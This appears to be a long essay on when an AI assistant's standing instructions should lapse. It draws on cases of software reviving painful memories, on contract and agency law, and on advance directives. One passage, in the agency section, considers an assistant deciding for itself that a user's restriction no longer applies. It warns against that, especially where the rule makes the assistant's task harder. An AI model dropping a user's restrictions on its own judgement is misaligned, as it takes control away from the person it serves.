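An outdated record of someone's life can hurt the person it describes, whereas an outdated line in an instruction file usually wastes some of a programmer's time. After a death, a breakup or a lost pregnancy, people may dread names, photos and products they were glad to see a week earlier, while the software still treats these as favourites.

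### Three public cases

In December 2014, Facebook showed the web designer Eric Meyer an advertisement for Year in Review, a feature that made an album of a user's year. It read "Eric, here's what your year looked like!" and featured a photo of his daughter Rebecca, who had died that June, aged six, according to MPR News' *Facebook finds not everyone likes 'Year in Review' app* (2014). In *Inadvertent Algorithmic Cruelty*, Meyer (2014) wrote that he had avoided making an album, but the advertisement kept returning with new party backgrounds. Users could hide it through a menu, though he thought few people would know that.

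Facebook picked photos by how many reactions they received, according to PBS's *Facebook's inability to be 'human' results in messy 'Year in Review'* (2014). Meyer pointed out that software can't easily distinguish a photo with many likes because it is funny from one with many likes because it is heartbreaking. He suggested that Facebook ask users before showing them the photo, and let them choose never to be asked again. Facebook apologised to him, SFist (2014) reported.

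Gillian Brockell, a video editor at *The Washington Post*, was 32 weeks pregnant in 2018 when her son died. She kept seeing advertisements for pregnant women and marked them as not relevant. According to BuzzFeed News' *This Mom Of A Stillborn Baby Is Calling On Tech Companies*, she then saw advertisements for nursing bras and pushchairs, and the credit-monitoring company Experian invited her to finish registering her child. Brockell concluded that the software had taken her clicks to mean she had given birth to a healthy baby. She could not see why she was shown these advertisements, so the change may have had another cause, such as marketing timed to her due date.

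Rob Goldman, Facebook's head of advertising, apologised to Brockell and directed her to a setting that hides parenting advertisements, according to Firstpost's *Facebook, Twitter receive open letter by bereaved mother*. She got it to work but found it needlessly complicated. In a reply quoted by Aleteia (2018), she objected that she had never asked for these advertisements. The companies had worked out from what she shared that she was pregnant, and she wanted them to use similar clues to tell when to stop.

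The journalist Lauren Goode cancelled her wedding in 2019, and in 2021 she described how online services were still reminding her of it. In the discussion of TidBITS's *The Unforgettable Wedding (That Never Happened)*, a reader noted that Apple's Photos app lets people turn off notifications about old photos or ask to see less of a particular person or place. But the app groups photos mainly by date, person, holiday and place, so it has no category that would let someone hide everything connected with a cancelled wedding.

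### Why blocking an ex-partner often fails

In *Am I Never Going to Be Free of All This Crap?*, Pinter, Jiang and colleagues (2019) interviewed 19 American adults who had come across upsetting content about a former partner on Facebook between six days and five years after the breakup. Ten people saw old posts in On This Day, a feature that brings back past photos and messages. It showed one man a note in which his former wife had called him the best husband ever. Six saw upsetting posts in their main feed, and eleven came across their ex through other people, such as in the comments under a friend's photo.

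The researchers recruited people because they had had such an experience, so the study can't show how common it is, but it does help explain why the obvious remedies failed. One man deleted everything he could find about a relationship from his timeline, but On This Day still found items stored elsewhere in his profile. A woman could remove her own photos of an ex-boyfriend but not the ones on her family's pages, and her relatives took offence when she untagged herself from those.

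Another woman blocked her ex-husband, his family and their mutual friends. Around the time of the divorce, Facebook was suggesting that she befriend relatives of his new girlfriend's then-wife. Pinter and colleagues call such surrounding connections the "social periphery", and blocking one person leaves most of them in place.

Many people also don't want a complete break. Seven of the 19 stayed Facebook friends with their ex, and only four had unfriended or blocked anyone using Facebook's features. By the time of the study, Facebook let users exclude a particular person from On This Day. The man who had seen his former wife's note learned this during his interview but hesitated to do it, because it would also remove the good memories from 13 years of his life.

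### Missing and misleading signals

Software can detect a loss only if something records it. *When ‘what’s on your mind’ is tragic, not happy* (University of Michigan School of Information, 2019) reports that people are far less likely to share sad news than happy news. Reporting a loss can also be difficult. *Pregnancy Apps and the Silencing of Loss*, a study in which sisters discussed loss with each other, found that the app Pregnancy+ hid the only place to register one.

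If nobody reports the loss, systems keep following the old timetable. Health Story Hub summarises a 2016 essay by a woman who deleted her pregnancy app after a miscarriage. Other companies had already bought her information, and a box of baby-formula samples arrived just before her due date.

*Pregnancy loss and unethical algorithms* (2021) argues that advertising systems can detect a pregnancy from a few searches, yet continue to show baby products to women who then search for the symptoms of pregnancy loss or join support groups. A system that counts activity related to pregnancy may treat those searches as continued interest and show more baby products. Some users in *Crossing Margins* (2024), a study of people's ethical concerns about software, also described the trauma of seeing baby advertisements after a miscarriage. Such accounts can't show how often the advertisements stop in time,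 because people whose advertisements stopped have little reason to write about it.

An AI assistant with access to several accounts has more ways to bring up a subject again. Suppose Bridget's mother dies, and Bridget deletes the saved memory "my mother visits every spring". The assistant can still find her mother's birthday in the calendar, her favourite biscuits in old supermarket orders and her name in years of email.

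### AI assistants that bring up the past

Google's *Building Personal Intelligence* describes how Gemini can recommend restaurants for a trip by drawing on hotel reservations, flight times and past restaurant bookings. In Creative Collaboration's *I moved on, but Gemini still can’t forget my ex-girlfriend* (2026), the writer asks Gemini where to go for a date night, six months after a breakup. Gemini suggests an Italian bistro and recommends the truffle risotto that the writer enjoyed there with the ex-girlfriend the previous spring.

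This is a single unconfirmed anecdote, but Google's *Gemini introduces Personal Intelligence* had warned that Gemini might struggle with relationship changes such as divorces. The assistant has to notice a change the user hasn't announced, as in *STALE*, and also work out that the user would rather not hear about the past.

*Before Bringing It Up* (Guo, He and Quan, 2026) reports interviews with eight users of AI companions about what the companions remembered. AI companions are chatbots designed for friendship, romance or role-play. One user was happily singing karaoke when the companion asked "are you okay?" because the user had been in a low mood two days earlier. Another user had tried to move on from a painful experience, but the companion kept returning to the details. These memories were accurate, so better record-keeping alone would not have prevented the problem.

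The researchers then wrote a prompt that makes a model assess, before using a memory, whether it is still valid, whether the user permits its use, whether it would improve the reply, why it matters now and how much can be concluded from it. The model can then ignore the memory, use it without mentioning it, mention it or ask the user first.

Guo, He and Quan tried the prompt on five models with 80 invented scenarios. Two AI judges, but no human users, compared the replies with those from a short, simple prompt. One judge preferred the new prompt in 36.5% of cases and the simple one in 21.3%. The other preferred them in 50.8% and 28.0%, and the remaining cases were ties. Much of this gain may come from the new prompt's general advice about conversation. On two of the models, the researchers compared the new prompt with a version that kept the general advice but left out the memory checks.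 The new prompt led this version by 6 to 8 percentage points, compared with about 20 over the simple prompt on the same models.

An assistant can easily raise a subject while trying to avoid it. In one scenario, a user who had just finished an exam wanted to celebrate. With the simple prompt, a model suggested putting aside the sleeplessness and the worries about failing, which reminded the user of both.

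### Comparing the remedies

| Remedy | What the user has to do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Hide a topic | Find the setting | Related items may be filed under other topics |
| Reset everything | Confirm once | Useful preferences go too, and the subject may return |
| Set a "do not mention" rule | Name the person or subject | The software may miss photos or places linked to it |
| Have the assistant ask first | Answer a question | The question may be a painful reminder |
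| Let the software infer the loss | Nothing | It may be wrong or intrusive |

In *You've Changed. Shouldn't Your Algorithm?*, Trattner (2026) argues that a deliberate request should outrank past behaviour. Trattner, who studies news recommendations, imagines a reader whose friend is being tested for a serious illness. The reader spends two weeks watching videos about it. The results are reassuring, but the feed keeps showing content about the illness. Neither finishing a video nor skipping a post shows what the person wanted.

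Trattner wants an explicit pause or removal to last for its stated period unless the user deliberately changes it. Reading one related article shouldn't end it. Existing controls are weaker. Facebook has accepted requests in users' own words since October 2026, but combines them with its other signals. TikTok says its topic controls do not remove a subject entirely. Instagram offers a full reset, but then learns from the user's behaviour again and could rebuild the interest they wanted to remove.

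Trattner's rule seems right after a loss, even though people change their minds without updating their settings, and their behaviour may be the first sign of it. The user can still search for a subject that the system blocks for too long, but if the system drops the block too early, they may come across a dead child's photo without warning.

OpenAI gives "don't bring up Stan again" as an example of an instruction that ChatGPT should carry into later chats. Users can also select "Don't mention this again" beside some items in the memory summary. According to OpenAI's help page, the option reduces future references but doesn't delete the original source. A user who never wants to hear about Stan might reasonably expect the references to stop.

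Deletion has its own problems. Assistants can bring back memories that users have deleted, according to the Columbia Journalism Review, and Android Authority found that specific facts are hard to find in Gemini's activity log. Deleting every trace of Sarah could also make the bistro more likely to come up, because Gemini might still find the booking in an email but would have no record of why it should avoid the place.

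A "do not mention" rule therefore has to keep some record of the subject. But if the software puts "never mention Stan" in the prompt, the model reads his name before every answer. The earlier experiments with Qwen showed that a reminder of outdated information can make a weak model more likely to use it. It would be safer to have separate software apply the rule and remove any retrieved items about Stan before the model sees them. Guo, He and Quan acknowledge that their own prompt provides no such barrier.

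### Whether software should infer a loss

Brockell wanted companies to notice her loss without being told, and some losses do leave traces in social media data. *From "I love you babe" to "leave me alone"* (2014) found that Twitter users lost about 20 friends or followers on average around a breakup. *Data Innovation in Demography, Migration and Human Mobility* (2022) notes that women report miscarriages and stillbirths on Twitter, and suggests that researchers could use such posts to track how often these happen. One reader of Meyer's post proposed that Year in Review skip a photo if at least 10% of its comments contained words such as "sorry" or "condolences".

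An estimate for a whole population can be accurate despite many mistakes about individuals, but each mistake by an assistant affects someone. A pregnant woman may search for the symptoms of miscarriage because she is worried. If the software wrongly concludes that she has miscarried, it does little harm by hiding pram advertisements, but it may terrify her by offering grief counselling.

Even a correct guess can be intrusive. The woman who received the formula samples had told almost no one about her pregnancy before she lost it. A message of sympathy would have shown her that a company knew, and would have revealed the loss to anyone else who saw her screen. An inferred loss is therefore a better reason to hold back unrequested photos and advertisements than to mention the loss.

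Leaving out a loss can also hurt. Another of Meyer's readers had lost her mother in February, but her Year in Review began in the spring and she couldn't add the earlier months. She felt that Facebook was "somehow erasing my loss". A third reader's album began and ended with photos of a father who had died that year. The reader found this painful but shared the album anyway because it showed what the year had been like.

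Some people look for material about their loss. An analysis of 200 items posted under an Instagram hashtag about miscarriage found that people often shared their experiences to seek or offer support, according to NEJM Journal Watch. *Remember You* (2026) reports interviews with people who use AI to simulate conversations with dead relatives or friends. Software that leaves a subject out of its suggestions should therefore still let the user find it.

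Meyer's proposal avoids much of the dilemma because Facebook could ask everyone "Would you like to see your year?" without knowing who was grieving. Asking "Should I stop showing you photos of Rebecca?" would itself have been a reminder. Guo, He and Quan similarly recommend questions that are easy to decline and don't reveal the memory they are about. Such questions work for an optional album but would be tiresome before every restaurant suggestion.

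### When a "do not mention" rule should end

A rule made in the first weeks of grief may not suit the user a year later. One participant in *Customizing Emotional Support* (2025), a study of people who built their own chatbots, wanted to block certain memories and reactivate them later, since people may become more willing to revisit the past.

An end date is a poor way to decide when such a rule should lapse. If Bridget's rule against mentioning her mother expired after 12 months, the assistant might start mentioning her again around the anniversary of the death. Regularly asking Bridget whether she still wants the rule is little better, because the question would itself bring up her mother.

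It is better to wait until Bridget raises the subject. If she asks for her mother's soup recipe, the assistant should find it but keep the rule, and still leave her mother out of next week's dinner suggestions. If Bridget begins to talk about her mother often, the assistant can ask during one of those conversations whether she still wants the rule. It can also list the rule in Bridget's settings, where she can remove it without being asked.

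Bridget's rule should cover only reminders she doesn't need. If a solicitor emails her about a deadline for her mother's estate, the assistant should still tell her. A rule about Stan can also do harm if he and the user make up and the assistant leaves him off a party guest list. Once the user's calendar shows dinner with Stan every Friday, asking about the rule is unlikely to upset anyone.

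## Judging whether a change ends the instruction: tests from contract and agency law

An assistant that learns that Bridget's son has started school still has to decide whether the news ends her meeting rule. Ancient philosophers discussed this kind of question. In Plato's *Republic*, Socrates and his host agree that a man who has borrowed weapons from a friend should not return them if the friend goes mad and then demands them back. Cicero repeats the example with a sword in *On Duties* and adds an advocate who promises to appear for a client, but whose son then falls dangerously ill. Cicero thinks the advocate may stay with his son and that the client would be wrong to complain.

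Seneca wrote in *On Benefits* that others can hold him to a promise only if everything is the same as when he made it. He did not apply this strictly, since he would keep a promise to go out to dinner in cold weather, but not in snow. Medieval church lawyers turned the idea into an unstated condition in every promise, which later lawyers named *clausula rebus sic stantibus*, roughly "provided that things stay as they are". Something always changes, so a literal reading would release everyone from every promise. Courts have therefore had to work out which changes are serious enough to release someone.

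### Impossible, pointless or merely more expensive

English courts long allowed almost no exceptions. In *Paradine v Jane* (1647), a tenant owed rent even for the time an enemy army kept him off the land.

The modern law begins with *Taylor v Caldwell* (1863). In May 1861, two promoters agreed to hire the Surrey Gardens and Music Hall for a series of concerts, according to the agreement reproduced on Trans-Lex, an online database of commercial law. The hall burned down before the first concert, through no fault of its owners, and the promoters sued unsuccessfully for the money they had spent on preparations. In the passage reprinted in Chicago-Kent College of Law's *Taylor v. Caldwell*, the judge reasoned that both sides must have known from the beginning that the concerts depended on the hall, so the contract contained an unstated condition that the hall would still exist.

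Few standing instructions become impossible to follow in this way, so the more useful cases involve contracts that the parties could still perform but that no longer served their purpose.

In *Krell v Henry* (1903), Henry had hired Krell's flat on Pall Mall for 26 and 27 June 1902, when King Edward VII's coronation processions were due to pass. The letters on Trans-Lex show that he hired it for the days but not the nights, and they do not mention the coronation. When the king fell ill and the processions did not take place, Henry refused to pay the remaining £50, and the Court of Appeal ruled in his favour. He could still have used the flat, but both men had understood that he was paying for a view of the processions.

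The same court reached the opposite result in *Herne Bay Steam Boat Company v Hutton* (1903). Hutton had hired a boat to take paying passengers to the king's naval review and on a cruise around the fleet. The king's illness also stopped the review, but the court held Hutton to the contract.

Mr Justice Marcus Smith explained the difference between Hutton's case and Henry's in the High Court's *Canary Wharf v. EMA* (2019). A party whose only complaint is that the price now looks too high has made a bad bargain and must keep to it. Hutton could still have run his cruise, so a lower hire charge would have resolved his complaint, but no discount would have given Henry his view.

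A version of this test works for instructions. If food prices rise, raising the limit to $70 would make Bridget's grocery permission as useful as before. But if she moves in with someone who does all the shopping, changing the limit would not restore the permission's usefulness.

### "Radically different"

The usual English test comes from *Davis Contractors v Fareham UDC* (1956). A builder had agreed to put up 78 houses for a council in eight months, but a shortage of labour stretched the work to 22 months and raised the cost. The builder argued that the contract had ended and that the council should pay a fair price for the work. The House of Lords disagreed because the builder was still putting up the same houses, even though the work was slower and made a loss. Lord Radcliffe wrote that a change ends a contract only if it would make performance "a thing radically different from that which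 was undertaken by the contract".

*Canary Wharf* shows how much can depend on how a judge describes the change. In 2011 the European Medicines Agency (EMA), an EU body, committed to a 25-year lease of a London headquarters. After the UK voted to leave the EU, the EU ordered the agency to move to Amsterdam, and the agency argued that Brexit would end the lease. Otherwise it would have to pay for two headquarters, and rent and service charges for the London one had come to about €17.7 million in 2017.

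Marcus Smith accepted that Brexit was a "seismic event" and that nobody drafting the lease in 2011 could be expected to plan for it. But he defined the relevant change more broadly, as the agency having to leave its building for reasons beyond its control. Such a change was foreseeable over 25 years, and the lease covered it by letting the agency transfer or sublet the space under strict conditions. The agency had also asked for the right to leave early and did not get it, though it received generous terms on rent. He therefore ruled that the agency had to keep paying.

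The High Court was just as strict in May 2026, in *Into Nominee One Limited & Anor v Study Group UK Limited*. The tenant of a residential college in Brighton had discovered combustible insulation and missing fire barriers in the walls and said the building was unsafe to occupy. The judge assumed the tenant's evidence was correct and still ruled for the landlord without a full trial. The lease required the tenant to rebuild the whole property if necessary, and it gave no guarantee that the building would suit any purpose. The judge could find no case in which a tenant had been released from a lease on this ground.

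### Ending a duty or suspending it

American courts often follow the *Restatement (Second) of Contracts* (1981), a summary of the law by the American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and academics. It deals with changed circumstances mainly in these sections:

| Section | What the event did | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| 261 | Made performance impracticable | The duty ends |
| 265 | Largely defeated a party's main purpose | That party's remaining duties end |
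| 269 | Did either of these, but only temporarily | The duty is suspended, unless performing it later would be materially more burdensome |

Sections 261 and 265 also require that the contract rested on a *basic assumption* that the event would not happen, and that the party asking to be excused did not cause the event. Even then, the duty remains if the contract or the circumstances indicate that it should.

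Foreseeable events rarely excuse a party from performing a contract. According to Bloomberg Government's *NY Courts Offer Little Escape for Contracts Upended by Tariffs*, businesses will struggle to use President Trump's tariffs as an excuse, since he imposed tariffs in his first term and promised more in his 2024 campaign. The National Law Review describes two earlier cases in which courts rejected defences based on tariffs.

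The law firm Seyfarth's note *Reemergence of the Doctrine of Temporary Impracticality or Frustration Under Section 269* (2020) gives examples of suspension. In a 1987 Delaware case, a leased car spent three months in a repair shop and the customer tried to cancel the four-year lease. The court excused the payments for those months but kept the lease in force. A suspension can also last so long that it becomes permanent. One company had agreed to reprocess an electricity supplier's spent nuclear fuel, but an indefinite moratorium stopped all such work. By the time the moratorium ended years later, the industry had practically disappeared, and a court released the company from its duty.

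Two state supreme courts adopted parts of these rules in 2024, according to the American Law Institute's *State Supreme Courts Adopt Contracts 2d Sections* (2025). In Minnesota, a gym sought to recover three and a half months' rent from when Covid rules had kept it closed. The court held that a temporary closure could only suspend the duty to pay. The gym recovered nothing because it had not shown that paying after it reopened would have been any harder.

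In the Arizona case, a man had accepted a plea deal of 12 years in prison as a repeat offender, partly because of an old marijuana conviction that a new law then let him have erased. A lower court threw out the whole deal. The state supreme court held that the deal could survive, but that if he was resentenced to more or less than 12 years, the side that lost out could choose to end it. In England, by contrast, frustration ends a contract automatically, whatever the parties want. The Arizona approach suits an assistant better because Bridget may have a use for her rule that the assistant does not know about.

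### Changing the contract instead

English judges who find a contract frustrated cannot rewrite it for the new circumstances, but judges in some other countries can. German courts developed this power in the 1920s, when hyperinflation had made old debts almost worthless, and since 2002 it has been in section 313 of the Civil Code (BGB). A party can ask for changes if:

- the circumstances on which the contract was based have changed significantly
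- the parties would not have made the same contract if they had foreseen this
- it would be unreasonable to hold that party to the original terms, considering in particular who bore the risk

Under German law, a party can end a contract because circumstances have changed only if adapting it is impossible or would be unreasonable for one side. In 2022 Germany's Federal Court of Justice ruled that a clothing shop might be entitled to lower rent for a Covid closure. It sent the case back because the lower court had halved the rent without weighing the particular circumstances.

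France resisted this idea for much longer. In 1876 its highest civil court refused to let a canal owner raise an irrigation fee that dated from the 1560s. Article 1195 of the Civil Code, in force since 2016, now allows a party to ask for new terms if an unforeseeable change makes performance excessively onerous and that party had not accepted the risk. The party must keep performing during the negotiations, according to the translation by French Business Law. If the parties cannot agree within a reasonable time, a judge may revise or end the contract at either party's request.

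The UNIDROIT Principles, a set of model rules for international contracts, take a similar approach to hardship. An event counts as hardship only if it fundamentally alters the balance of the contract, either by raising the cost of what one party provides or by lowering the value of what it receives. The official commentary once suggested that a change of 50% would probably be enough, but later editions dropped the figure.

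### The questions a judge asks

Although these systems differ, judges consider much the same points, and most of them make sense for an instruction too:

| Question | Where it mattered | For a standing instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Did the event contradict a basic assumption? | The coronation flat | What did the user take for granted? |
| How large is the change? | The 78 houses | Does following the instruction still achieve anything? |
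| Was it foreseeable? | The EMA's lease | Did the user expect it and allow for it? |
| Who accepted the risk? | The Brighton college | Who loses if the assistant carries on? |
| Is it temporary? | The car in the repair shop | Is the old situation likely to return? |
| Should the duty end or change? | The German clothing shop | Would a new time, limit or scope be enough? |

An assistant that recorded the user's reason for an instruction can often answer the question about basic assumptions immediately. If no reason was recorded, the assistant should still try to infer it from the circumstances. The coronation letters didn't state Henry's purpose, but anyone who knew the dates and the address could have worked out what he was paying for.

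### When an agent's authority lapses

Contracts are made between two parties who each want something. Bridget's relationship with her assistant is more like the legal relationship between a *principal*, a person who wants something done, and an *agent*, a person who agrees to do it on the principal's behalf and under the principal's control. This is only an analogy because, as Kleinberger (2011) explains in a textbook on agency law, a computer program cannot legally be an agent, even when it acts as an intermediary.

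The American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006) sets out when an agent's authority ends. An agent may renounce it, and a principal may revoke it at almost any time, even after agreeing not to. Under section 3.09, authority also ends when circumstances change so that the agent "should reasonably conclude that the principal no longer would assent" to what the agent is doing.

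Suppose a landowner asks an agent to sell a field for $50,000, and the agent then hears that a neighbour has struck oil. The landowner has not cancelled the instruction, and the sale is still possible. A court applying the contract tests would probably see only a bad bargain. Under agency law, however, the authority to sell has lapsed, because the agent ought to realise that the landowner would no longer want to sell at that price.

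Section 2.01 adds that the agent must reasonably believe, when acting, that the principal wants the action. Even after Bridget gave it permission to buy groceries, an assistant that followed this rule would have to reasonably believe that she wanted each order when it placed it. Usually it would have no reason to doubt that she did.

The word "should" makes the standard objective, so an agent who overlooks obvious news can't use that failure as an excuse. A model that has read about a user's broken leg and still plans a bike ride, as many did in *STALE*, would fail this test. But the agent isn't held to facts it couldn't be expected to know. Frustration can end a contract before either side has heard of the event, whereas authority under section 3.09 depends on what the agent could reasonably work out. Notice can also matter under state law. The Montana Legislature's *Circumstances that terminate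 agency* ends an agency when its term expires or its subject no longer exists, but only for people who have notice of this.

### Why the agency test fits better

Contract law makes it hard to escape a promise when circumstances change, because the other party relies on it. Canary Wharf needed the EMA's rent to finance the building, and releasing the EMA would have shifted a loss to Canary Wharf that the lease had put on the EMA. If Bridget starts taking meetings at 9, her assistant loses nothing. Because she can cancel the rule whenever she likes, nobody needs protection if it lapses, and the only question is whether she still wants it.

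Because of this difference, foreseeability can count in favour of ending an instruction, whereas in contract law it counts against ending a duty, because a party who could see the change coming should have bargained for a way out. Bridget knew that her son would leave nursery one day, but she was giving an instruction in passing, and her mention of nursery suggests that she never meant the rule to outlast it.

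In the Brighton case, the High Court quoted a leading textbook's view that people who sign long contracts accept the risk that circumstances will change. A user who leaves an instruction in place for ten years has usually not accepted that risk, so the instruction's age is a reason to check it.

Sometimes other people do rely on the assistant. If Bridget's neighbour has agreed to stay in for her parcels, the assistant should warn the neighbour before it redirects them. Agency law has a separate rule for this problem. An agent whose actual authority has ended may still have *apparent authority*, which lasts as long as an outsider can reasonably believe the agent is acting for the principal. A supermarket that accepts an order without being told that Bridget's permission has lapsed may therefore expect her to pay for it. That makes it more important to judge correctly whether the permission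 has lapsed, but it does not give the assistant a reason to keep ordering.

### What speaks against it

The agency test relies heavily on the agent's judgement. A judge in a contract case can read the lease, while an assistant has to predict what Bridget would say if asked. Two careful assistants might disagree, so Bridget could not be sure which of her rules were still in force. Schauer values rules because the person following them doesn't reopen the decision, and Bridget would lose some of that benefit.

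An AI also lacks the legal reasons that human agents have to be careful. A human agent owes the principal a duty of loyalty and may have to pay for a bad decision, which a court can examine afterward. Nobody examines an assistant's decision to ignore a rule unless the user happens to notice. If the rule makes the assistant's task harder, such as a ban on buying from the cheapest shop, the assistant should be especially suspicious of any argument that the user has probably stopped caring about it.

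Models also make mistakes when applying such a test. The small models that Park and colleagues tested often gave up a conclusion after losing only one of the reasons for it. False alarms can easily outnumber real changes.

These objections are strongest when an instruction restricts the assistant. Section 3.09 concerns authority, and when authority ends, the agent can do less. Dropping a restriction such as "never share my address" would instead let the assistant do more, which the rest of agency law does not support. An agent must follow the principal's lawful instructions and act only within its authority, so the assistant would need good reason to believe that Bridget now wants it to share her address. It is not enough that her original worry seems to have passed.

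It therefore makes sense to use agency law's low bar for withdrawing a permission and something closer to contract law's high bar for lifting a restriction. A permission should lapse when a sensible agent would doubt that the user still wants it used. A restriction should stay until the user removes it or its purpose has plainly gone, as the purpose of hiring the Pall Mall rooms had once the coronation procession was postponed. If lifting the restriction could do serious harm, only the user should remove it.

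### The nursery rule after the son starts school

Bridget's meeting rule is partly a permission, because it lets the assistant turn people down in her name. If the rule lapses, the assistant loses that authority and shows her the invitations instead.

Under the contract tests, Bridget has a good argument that the rule has lost its purpose. She gave nursery as her reason, and her son no longer goes there. But she could easily have foreseen this and said "until he starts school", and declining meetings is no harder than before. A judge as strict as those in the lease cases would probably keep the rule in force until she cancelled it. The agency test gives different answers depending on what else the assistant knows:

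| What the assistant knows | Contract tests | Agency test |
|---|---|---|
| Her son has started school | Rule probably continues | Doubtful, since a school run may have replaced the nursery run |
| Her partner does the school run, and she has accepted three 9 o'clock meetings | Rule probably continues | Rule ends |
| Her partner does the school run, but her working day now starts at 10 | Rule continues | Rule continues, for a new reason |

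The answers from agency law are closer to what a good human assistant would do. Under the contract tests, the assistant in the second case would keep declining the kind of meeting that Bridget now accepts.

The doubtful case depends on how one describes the change, as *Canary Wharf* did. The rule has lost its basis if it depended on nursery, but not if it depended on having a small child to drop off in the morning, since only the destination has changed. Bridget's words fit the narrower description, nursery, but people usually mention the particular thing they are doing rather than its general category. The assistant should consider both descriptions and look for facts that would help it choose between them, such as when the school day begins and who takes the boy.

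Contract law is more useful than agency law when the change is temporary or partial. Section 3.09 provides only for authority to end, so it doesn't readily cover a nursery that closes in August and reopens in September. Under Section 269, the rule is suspended during the closure and then applies again. The German approach helps if the school gates open at 8:40 and Bridget can be at her desk by 9:15. She then needs a rule about meetings before 9:15, and ending the old rule altogether would leave her with calls during the school run. A German judge can impose new terms because he or she is independent of both parties. The assistant has only the authority Bridget gave it, so it can suggest 9:15 but should leave the choice to her.

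## Advance directives: when the person who gave the instruction has changed

Bridget can settle any doubt about her meeting rule by answering a question. An *advance directive* is an instruction about future medical care that applies once the person who wrote it has lost *capacity* and can no longer settle such doubts. Capacity is the ability to understand, remember and weigh the information a decision requires, and to communicate a choice.

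Directives are easier to follow when the patient is in a permanent coma and has no new wishes. A patient with dementia may still want things, including things the directive refuses. The standard example is Margo, a woman with Alzheimer's disease whom the medical student Andrew Firlik described in 1991. She lost her place in her detective novels from one day to the next and kept painting the same picture, but he thought she was one of the happiest people he had known. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin later imagined that Margo had signed a document years earlier, refusing treatment for any life-threatening illness if she developed Alzheimer's, and that she now had pneumonia, which antibiotics would probably cure.

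### Whether the earlier wish should win

Dworkin thought the doctors should follow the document. In *Life's Dominion* (1993) he distinguished *experiential interests*, such as enjoying music, from *critical interests*, which are interests in seeing what one values come about. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Advance Directives and Substitute Decision-Making* gives the example of a sailor who cares about a wooden boat. Preserving the boat serves the sailor's interest even after the sailor dies. Margo's interest in not ending her life with dementia could likewise survive, even though she no longer understands it. Dworkin also argued that respecting people's autonomy includes respecting decisions they made in advance, which he called *precedent autonomy*.

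Rebecca Dresser, a law professor, objects that the doctors are deciding about the patient in front of them, whose past they can't improve. She also doubts that people who sign advance directives know enough about life with dementia. The example of the sailor's boat is a fair answer to her first point, but not to her second. Margo's reason for refusing treatment matters as much as the instruction itself. If she expected to be miserable, her prediction was wrong. But if she thought dementia undignified however pleasant it was, her happiness doesn't show that she was mistaken.

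The philosopher Agnieszka Jaworska thinks Dworkin requires too much of patients before their present wishes count. Dworkin's idea of autonomy combines holding values with being able to act on them, and Alzheimer's can destroy the ability to act while the values remain. A woman who once prized her independence may now care most about her family, but be too confused to act on that alone. Jaworska would let her present values decide and have other people help her act on them. Margo's doctors would then need to know whether she still values anything or only enjoys things, which may be hard to tell. Seana Shiffrin requires even less, arguing that anyone who can still make choices has a claim to have them respected. That protects more patients, but it leaves directives with little authority over those who are conscious.

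A more radical objection is that the patient may no longer be the same person. Derek Parfit argued in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that survival consists largely of psychological links such as memories and intentions, and that these can weaken gradually. If severe dementia breaks enough of them, Margo's document is like an instruction about a stranger's medical care.

Allen Buchanan replied that a loss great enough to end one person's existence would rarely leave another person in their place. He and Dan Brock argued that if the surviving patient is no longer a person, the earlier self has "something like a property right" to decide what happens to the patient, much as people may decide what happens to their corpse. The comparison is weak because the patient, unlike a corpse, may still enjoy music or feel pain. A better reply is that nobody accepts the objection's other consequences. For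 example, Margo's family would have to conclude that her house and pension belonged to someone who no longer existed.

Jeff McMahan avoids this problem by arguing that the same person can survive with much weaker ties to her earlier interests. Jaworska then argues that a few years of dementia can do only limited damage to the story of a good life, whereas the present patient could lose her life. That is a good argument for giving Margo the antibiotics, but it would also justify overriding almost any advance refusal of life-saving treatment if the patient is now contented, even a refusal she had carefully considered.

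### Ulysses contracts

In Homer's *Odyssey*, Ulysses has his crew tie him to the mast before they pass the Sirens and tells them to ignore him if he begs for release. In a *Ulysses contract*, a person asks others to overrule them later. Someone with bipolar disorder might ask in advance to be admitted to hospital at the first signs of mania, even if they refuse at the time.

The case for following such a request is stronger than for following Margo's document. People with bipolar disorder have often had earlier episodes, so they know what they are describing. After they recover, they can also say whether others were right to overrule them, whereas Margo will not recover. Gergel and colleagues (2021) analysed comments from 565 people with bipolar disorder in a UK survey and found that 82% supported the idea. These people had chosen to comment, though, and supporting the idea is easier than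 living through it.

*Autonomy and the Moral Authority of Advance Directives* argues that respecting autonomy means honouring only desires the person still has. This is hard to reconcile with Ulysses contracts, in which people ask in advance to be treated during a future episode of illness even if they refuse at the time. During mania, a person may have no desire for treatment. The paper discusses temporary loss of capacity as an objection to its view.

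English law gives self-binding contracts little force. Ruck Keene (2026) writes in *Advance Decisions* that people can refuse treatment in advance but can't demand it, and that a clause telling doctors to ignore later contrary behaviour doesn't bind them. Dutch mental health law recognises self-binding declarations, but a judge must still authorise compulsory care.

Software already enforces a mild form of advance directive. GAMSTOP, a British scheme, lets people block themselves from licensed gambling websites for six months, a year or five years, and they can't cancel early. The block covers one activity and does no serious harm if the user later regrets it, so nobody needs to judge whether the user is thinking clearly.

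### When a refusal lapses in English law

Section 25 of the *Mental Capacity Act 2005* lists the ways in which an advance refusal of treatment can lose its force. Its author can withdraw it while they still have capacity, or later give someone else power over the same decision. The harder cases involve two other grounds:

- **Inconsistent conduct:** the person has done something "clearly inconsistent with the advance decision remaining his fixed decision".
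- **Unanticipated circumstances:** there are reasonable grounds to believe that the person did not foresee the present circumstances, and that foreseeing them would have affected the decision.

A court applied similar ideas before the Act, in a 2003 case about a woman who had refused blood transfusions as a Jehovah's Witness and later returned to Islam. Her refusal no longer applied because it depended on a faith she had given up.

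In *Re PW* (2021), Mr Justice Poole had to decide a less obvious case. Mrs W, an 80-year-old Jehovah's Witness with dementia, was severely anaemic and could have bled to death at any time. In 2001 she had refused blood "under any and all circumstances". On the afternoon before the hearing, she told a doctor that she would accept a transfusion to save her life if the blood was free from disease. Half an hour later she refused, and said "In that case, I'll die."

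Poole ruled that Mrs W's refusal was no longer valid. He held that the court may consider a person's words as well as their actions, including what they do after losing capacity. Judges should not strain to find an inconsistency, but wavering may show that a decision is no longer "fixed". He also relied on her earlier conduct. She had given her children power over most of her medical care without mentioning blood, although she knew they disliked her religion, and she had asked the hospital to remove a "do not resuscitate" notice.

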